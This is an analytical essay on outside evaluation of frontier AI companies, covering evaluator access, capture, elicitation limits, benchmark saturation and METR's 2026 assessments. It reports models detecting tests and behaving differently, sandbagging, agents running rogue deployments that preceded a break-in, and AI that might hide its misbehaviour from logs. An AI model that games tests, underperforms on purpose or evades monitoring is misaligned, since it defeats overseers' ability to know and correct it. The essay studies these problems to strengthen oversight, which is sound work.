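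Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. The forum's launch event had speakers from METR, AVERI, the AI research lab Transluce and others. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends that evaluators also receive, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, facts about its training, the company's own test results and its known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. The standard also requires that payment not depend on the result.

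AEF-1 sets a useful minimum, and a shared text saves both sides from negotiating every contract from scratch. But a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is "sufficient", and Charnock and colleagues note that neither the standard nor the EU code explains concretely when a given kind of access is necessary. AEF-1 also covers only the testing of a system, whereas the answer to the question about Anthropic's research depended on payroll, computing and working habits.

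According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, draft EU rules would let the European Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure, and use every level of access that a company grants its own employees.

### A desk inside the company

Amodei's offer of 12 September 2026 went beyond any of these standards. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Amodei wanted the evaluators partly to confirm whether the slowdown he was calling for had happened.

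Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, says that embedded evaluators, unlike visiting testers, could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees directly. The company also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

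The METR team that began this kind of work in October has six people, and Anthropic has given them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is to publish its results. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, including how tests of them go wrong, and to hold no shares in the company they assess.

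*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing company Apollo Research, argues for this arrangement on the grounds that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo stood to benefit, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports both points.

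OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. People are already starting to use "embedded" as loosely as "audit".

### Documents, people and friends

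Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. This is overstated, since METR learned a good deal from a handful of figures in Anthropic's private report. But METR knew which question it wanted to answer. An auditor without a question needs somebody to explain which documents matter, and the engineer who wrote them is often the best person to ask.

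Chiodo also fears that criticism becomes harder once auditors get to know the staff. The auditors have a badge and a desk, they enjoy the Friday drinks, and the staff "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who come to share a company's outlook may stop noticing its faults, even if nobody pressures them.

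Answering one of these objections makes the other harder to answer. An evaluator who spends two years among the staff learns more than one who keeps his distance, but may become less willing to criticize the company. There is little evidence of capture so far. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR published a finding that must have been unwelcome to the company, less than two months after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. But eleven weeks is too short to test the objection, because capture would take years.

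A referee can reduce the danger without giving up the interviews. Nuclear regulators rotate their resident inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor in either direction. They also want several auditing organisations to be involved at the higher levels. A referee could also have people who have never worked at the company write the final judgement from the embedded team's notes. They would miss some context, but they wouldn't be influenced by friendships at the company.

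### Keeping the developer's secrets

A referee that can see a developer's secrets can also leak them. Charnock and colleagues describe how someone with access to word probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture, and how a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

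Some of these secrets matter for safety as well as profit. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a detailed account of how would help its rivals do the same. This makes it awkward for a referee to check whether the speedup is real, because the best evidence is also what the company has most reason to hide.

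Developers can limit the damage by controlling evaluators' access. They can let testers study a model's internals through an interface, so that the weights never leave the company's servers, or have them read the most sensitive documents on site. They can issue temporary accounts and log every file an evaluator opens. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip in which both sides can run a test without seeing each other's material, may eventually help more. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems not in commercial use.

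The referee also has to keep its tests secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments that stop the developer from watching the tests, so that it cannot train its models to pass them. This will be difficult for an evaluator who works on the developer's laptop in its office. If the company can see which files the evaluators open, it can also tell what they suspect.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen or a bet on a public prediction market. Even denying access to one model might let a listener guess that METR has access to another,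 so the policy covers that too. METR logs and reviews its slips and near misses.

METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time, but not how well they work over the following months. A developer about to hand over its research plans might reasonably ask for an audit that covers those months too. METR's internal limits on access also make its work harder to review, because when only a few researchers may see a model's output, few colleagues can check their work.

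## Why outside tests can miss what a model can do

Even a referee with good access to a model can underestimate its abilities, because success on a test proves more than failure does. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into similar networks, but one that fails may lack the skill, or may have run out of time, lacked a tool or misread the task. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability. How far the model's ability exceeds its score depends largely on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance.

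### How much effort changes the score

SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. In a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), the older model Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 per cent with light elicitation, meaning little effort to draw out its abilities, and 62.2 per cent with heavy elicitation. A tester who used only light elicitation would have underestimated the score the model could reach by nearly half.

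Some of that gap comes from the testers' skill in designing prompts and tools. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler factor, how far scores rise when testers let a model work for longer and answer more than once. The team, led from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. They set each budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts the model got automatic feedback on whether its answers were right, and in the other five it got none.

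| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget and larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
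| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, since it comes from only twelve problems and has a margin of error of plus or minus 11 points. But the pattern makes sense, because testers already give models generous budgets on the software benchmarks, so a larger budget adds little there.

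The hacking results are more worrying for a referee. The institute had earlier run ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The tests therefore don't show where the improvement would have stopped. McFadyen and colleagues also deliberately used simple methods, so a team that tailored its tools to each task might have got better results from the same models.

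Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. A referee that gives every model the same small budget may therefore underestimate how fast abilities are rising.

In *Frontier Lag* (2026), McFadyen and colleagues write that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". They want evaluators to publish a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single number. The curve would show what a casual user could get from the model at the low end and what a wealthy attacker could get at the high end. This is good advice, but producing the curve takes money and time, and outside testers are usually short of time.

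### What sixty failures rule out

Suppose a tester gives a model sixty independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. The tester wants to know the highest success rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of sixty straight failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.049, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 5 per cent. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts.)

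Even a 5 per cent success rate matters, because an attacker can keep trying. With 100 attempts, the probability of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The true rate may be zero, but the tester can't tell from sixty failures whether it is zero or 5 per cent.

To rule out a determined attacker, a referee has to make far more attempts than the attacker will. After 300 straight failures, the upper bound on the success rate is still about 1 per cent, and at that rate an attacker with 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same holds for any number of attempts, because the bound is defined as the rate at which that many attempts would nearly always include a success. Even an attacker with a tenth as many attempts as the tester could have up to a 26 per cent chance.

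Most tests fall far short of this. In the institute's main experiment, each model had five attempts at a task under each condition, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45 per cent. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if it succeeded at least twice in five attempts, which is a sensible way to exclude flukes when comparing generations of models. But a model that succeeds one time in ten would meet that threshold only about 8 per cent of the time, and a single success may be enough for an attacker.

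Repeated attempts are most useful when an attacker loses little by failing and can easily tell when an attempt has worked, as is often the case when breaking into a poorly defended computer. They help much less if each attempt takes months of laboratory work and may alert the police. A referee could therefore require a much longer run of failed attempts for hacking than for tasks where an attacker gets only a few tries.

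The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the same set-up as the tester. Sixty attempts that all begin with the same misunderstanding are closer to one attempt than to sixty independent ones. The tester's bound accounts for bad luck but not for weak elicitation, so it no longer applies if the attacker has better tools and therefore a different success rate.

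### When a high score overstates the danger

Testers can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the institute's experiment, letting a model answer repeatedly raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when the software told the model whether it was right, but by 9.3 points when it didn't. Someone who asks a model for help with an unsolved problem has no answer key. The main scoring also gave a model credit for its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

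A model can also score higher on a test because it saw related material in training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-Bench Verified increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software projects in training. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions, which can make scores too low. A referee can't assume that these two errors cancel out.

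Test results sometimes depend on how the testers treat odd runs. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and reported that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. A reader who saw only the final number would not know how much it depended on those choices.

Even a fair score on a hacking exercise is weak evidence of how the model would do against a company that is defending itself. The exercise's designers usually make sure there is a way in, and often nobody is trying to remove the intruder. One of the institute's tests covers a 32-step attack and gives credit for partial progress, so a model can earn a respectable score without taking over the network. If a referee treats such a score as proof of a real threat, it risks raising a false alarm that will make its next warning easier to ignore.

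### How quickly a test wears out

A test is most informative while some models pass it and others fail. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer rank them or show how much more they can do, a problem researchers call saturation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that improving models master the easy questions first, so the share of questions that still distinguish between them keeps shrinking. Many people can write new questions of easy or medium difficulty, but testers of frontier models need harder ones.

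Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks for language models and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the top five models had similar scores. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were already saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

These counts depend on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers calculated the margin of error using the square root of the number of questions in each benchmark instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 90 per cent on a benchmark of 900 questions and the fifth best scores 85 per cent. By the standard calculation, that gap is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But the researchers' formula treats the benchmark as if it had 30 questions and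 rates it as highly saturated. When they tried the standard calculation, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category. The claim that half of all benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less certain than the claim that some become saturated sooner than others.

Models can outgrow a test quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that asked AI systems to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks lasting "at least" 16 hours, and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. A referee in that position can still tell that a model has passed a warning threshold, but not by how much, and it may not notice that the next model is far stronger.

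Keeping a benchmark's questions secret may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no less saturation among benchmarks with private questions, although they had only four to examine. Larger benchmarks and those written by experts saturated less. A referee will probably have to keep commissioning harder tests as long as models keep improving, and should budget for that from the start.

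### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty for outside testers is that many AI models can tell when they are being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means that, given one transcript of each kind, a model rates the test as more test-like about 80 per cent of the time. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest.

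The experiment measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It didn't measure whether the model notices tests unprompted, or whether it behaves differently when it does. A model that does change its behaviour may act better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. So a referee can't assume that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than the test results.

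Developers have known for some time that models can detect tests. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during testing included the line "I think you're testing me". Similar remarks appeared in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one automated assessment. Anthropic stood by its conclusion that the model was safe but called for more realistic tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because its output mentioned being tested so often. That was sensible. A referee should be free to report that it couldn't reach a finding, since the alternative is a clean report based on bad evidence.

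A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The same paper examined six openly available models and found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal signals. Anthropic uses tools of this kind on its own models, and reported in November that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the tests are less reliable than they look but can't correct for it.

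Some evidence is reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two sets of findings. Sheshadri and colleagues examined whether 25 models complied with requests differently when they thought they were being observed, and only five showed a gap of more than 1 per cent. Knecht and colleagues found that models which said they were being tested mostly behaved much as they would have anyway. So models often recognise tests, but large changes in behaviour seem to be rarer. However, the newest models recognise tests best, and results from older ones may not hold for them.

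### Models that recognise the tester

In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the research lab Transluce, looked at whether models also react to who is using them. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities, in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- people with invented names and the same employers as the well-known group
- celebrities from outside AI
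- members of the general public

Claude saw an email address and a short note with the user's name and background, much as it might in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a moral dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests. Each task had 100 items for each identity.

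On average, the differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 percentage points less confident that it would solve the hard problems. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about as often as it did for the public, but was 10 percentage points more likely to reason before answering them.

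The effect was much larger for some people. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall shifts. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to question her motives or ask her to justify a borderline request. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI, it was 14 points more likely to question her motives or ask for a justification.

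The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two were less confident with Askell, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin. Newer models didn't react more strongly than older ones, but they generally mentioned who the user was less often in their reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 per cent of its traces, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 in 64 per cent. The rate was below 3 per cent in the latest Claude and GPT models, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent.

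The effect is probably smaller in general than it was for Askell, because the researchers chose her for having one of the largest shifts. When they repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th, though safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places. Zhong and colleagues also say nothing they saw was obviously harmful.

Still, a referee's staff are likely to be the kind of people these models treat differently. An evaluator who logs in under her own name from a known safety organisation may see slightly more cautious answers than the public does. Running the same test under many identities would show how large the difference is, and costs little. A harder problem is that testers used to be able to read a model's reasoning to find out whether it had recognised them, but that check no longer works well for the latest Claude and GPT models. "We don't really know how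 to solve it as a field," Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko.

### Models that hold back

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, leads testers to underestimate a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined how well testers can detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do worse on certain tests than they could. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviors that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

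The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

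However, the testers were able to undo the sandbagging. When they trained a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model returned to its full performance. The honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method may still be good enough for a referee, who mainly needs to know what the model can do rather than why its first score was lower.

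To use this method, testers need permission to train the model, which developers often don't give to outsiders. They also need a correct answer to a task where the model is holding back, because training on other tasks didn't help. For some dangerous tasks, a correct answer may not exist or may be too risky to write down.

The study was also small, with one team of testers and ten models, counting the practice round. The researchers had trained the sandbaggers to underperform. A model that underperformed without such training might reveal this in its reasoning and be easier to catch, or it might adapt to the testers and be harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they tried to sandbag. Their results show that a referee shouldn't accept a low score just because its experts saw nothing suspicious, but they don't show that commercial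 models are sandbagging today.

### Better tests or samples of real use

Developers are trying to counter evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic. But Anthropic acknowledges that simulated deployments are never perfect copies of real ones, and that it can't confidently rule out subtler forms of awareness. Newer models are also better at recognizing tests, so testers may have to keep improving their simulations so that their tests remain as effective.

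cheema suggests a different goal, called evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes someone is testing it. If that were so, it wouldn't matter how often the model recognised a test. Researchers can check for it by altering the internal signals linked to recognition and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Several groups have done this, according to Li and colleagues, and found that safety-relevant behaviour did change. This would give a referee the missing information about the size and direction of the bias. It requires white-box access, though, which gives a referee a good reason to ask for it.

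Another option is a measure that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Under his plan, no company would go past a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

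Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of a limit based on pretraining loss but found serious gaps in it. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He would keep the measure but add others, including the abilities of the finished model and its capacity to evade monitoring. Measuring these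 would still require testing the model, with all the problems that involves.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that test environments can't be trusted alone and that auditors also need to see what a model does in real use, "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objected that sampling real use "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

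They are each right about a different kind of risk. If the worry is that a model has a dangerous ability, Steinhardt has the better argument. A random sample will reveal the ability only if somebody happens to be using it, and by then it may be too late, so a referee has to look for such abilities with tests. But if the worry is that the model behaves better under observation than it does at work, the referee can settle the matter with a sample of its ordinary work but not with any amount of testing.

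Samples also have the same statistical limits as tests. If a referee reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand. For a product with a million sessions a day, that means up to about 1,000 bad ones. To find rare misconduct, a referee would need software that scans far more sessions than people can read, and customers may reasonably object to outsiders going through their conversations.

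The best place to start is probably with the company's own use of its models. Staff use new models for real work, often before release, so a sample of that work would show how a model behaves outside a test while there is still time to delay the launch. This partly answers Steinhardt's objection and avoids the problem of customers' privacy. A referee could also compare the sample with test results. If a model exceeds its instructions in 1 per cent of tests and in about 1 per cent of similar real tasks, the tests deserve more trust. If it does so three times as often in real work, the referee knows that the tests understate the problem, and roughly by how much.

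All of this depends on complete and accurate records. In October METR warned that AI systems could begin to hide evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should give the tools that record AI activity the same protection as their most important security systems. A referee that samples real use should therefore check that the model it monitors cannot edit the logs.

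## What outside evaluators did at the frontier companies in 2026

In 2026 METR carried out two assessments that came closer to a referee's work than any test of a finished model. In February and March it studied whether AI agents working inside four companies could escape human control. From August to October it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The companies took part voluntarily, and METR has been unusually frank about the compromises this required.

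### Four companies in one month

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. Each company gave METR access to the most capable model it was then using internally, including the model's raw reasoning traces. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR assessed companies rather than single models so that it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals instead of waiting for the next release.

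METR looked for the conditions for a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). The evidence came from its own tests, information from the companies, published sources, and a practice attack that an Anthropic employee had separately set up against Anthropic's defences. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected them to get substantially better at this within months.

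The period under assessment ended on 16 March. Two months later, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another the messages that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The incident is an imperfect test of METR's forecast, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running. But they were doing things that nobody had permitted and the people in charge didn't know about, which suggests METR was worried about the right thing. A yearly check would have missed the whole episode. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

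METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. The companies received a draft of that version a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some reports to companies for approval, so the new terms gave it more independence.

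A company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information, which limits what readers can conclude about the industry. If one company in four had a serious problem, and half of those companies withdrew to keep it out of print, only one in seven of the remaining companies would have a problem. There is no sign that any company withdrew, but readers would not have been told if one had.

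The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were removed without a note to the reader.

METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its judgements. This need was one reason it offered the silent exit. It also led METR to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases METR left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

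Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good practice, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may start to judge more of its criticisms that way. The lack of comparisons is probably a bigger loss, because a government or a large customer would want to know which of the four companies had the poorest controls, and a company has less reason to improve if nobody will say that it came last.

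The pilot relied partly on what companies told METR about their monitoring. METR and Redwood Research later directly tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found weaknesses in a three-week exercise. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. If OpenAI is right, outside testing led it to fix weaknesses, although the Hugging Face attack had also given it strong reasons to improve its monitoring.

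### Right answer, weak evidence

An outside reviewer can also check a company's reasoning. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

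METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to its review, so it published two reviews, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes. It recommended that people read the first. Publishing a review of the original text is good practice for a referee, because if a company can correct its report before anyone publishes a criticism, the public never learns how good the company's unaided work was.

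METR also urged Anthropic to report evidence that would show an acceleration earlier than a staff survey could. In August, METR looked at such evidence itself.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

The second assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and gave METR's small team what it called "unprecedented access" to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the list of data, which included measures from each main stage of training, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

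For the main estimate, METR measured how fast scores on Anthropic's overall index of model ability rose between March 2024 and October 2025, and how fast they have risen since. The second rate was about 1.9 times the first, so the past year brought nearly two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change in pace look more likely. With released models alone, Mowshowitz notes, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR dated the unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could start using them.

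The 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the estimate look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out METR's choice of which models to include. It also assumes a particular distribution of task difficulty. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which is outside the confidence interval. This can happen because this kind of index has no fixed scale. Each benchmark's difficulty is estimated from how well models do on it, so adding other companies' models can shift the scores of Anthropic's. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean that 1.4 may be nearer the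 truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that the comparison with them understates its progress. Which explanation is right matters a great deal, because a 40 per cent increase is less than half as large as a 90 per cent one.

Most of the METR team estimated "about twice as fast", but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Many readers have probably seen only the central figure, which AP (2026) used to summarise its story. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks whose results a computer or a person can easily grade. Anthropic's progress on messier work could be faster or slower.

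Many specialists had expected a smaller speed-up, which is one reason to take the finding seriously. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz says METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Investigators are less likely to have talked themselves into a result that surprised them. But Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so METR was partly confirming what the company had already disclosed.

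### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is much less certain than its estimate of the pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

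The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in the pace of progress, and the size of that increase is uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI adds 0.72 of the old pace, but if it is 1.4 times as fast, AI adds only 0.32.

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the figure is consistent with a doubling of progress, although it may seem absurdly high by comparison. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

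Cotra's argument starts from the fact that a company's models improve both because it trains them with more computing power and because its researchers find ways to use that power more efficiently. If each used to contribute half a unit of progress per year, doubling the total from 1 to 2 without faster growth in computing power would require researchers to raise their contribution from 0.5 to 1.5. They would have to find improvements three times as fast. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

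Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and output rises with the square root of labour. Finding improvements two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten times, close to the staff's 12, because a company that works faster runs out of easy ideas sooner.

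The match is less impressive than it looks. The square root comes from an assumption about how research works, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The result is also very sensitive to the estimated pace of progress. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same calculation, before the adjustment for easy ideas, gives about three times the labour instead of nine. The argument still shows that a modest-looking acceleration in a company's models can accompany a large change in how its researchers work.

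The speedup may have another explanation that involves little help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have done much of the development work. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same technique a year later.

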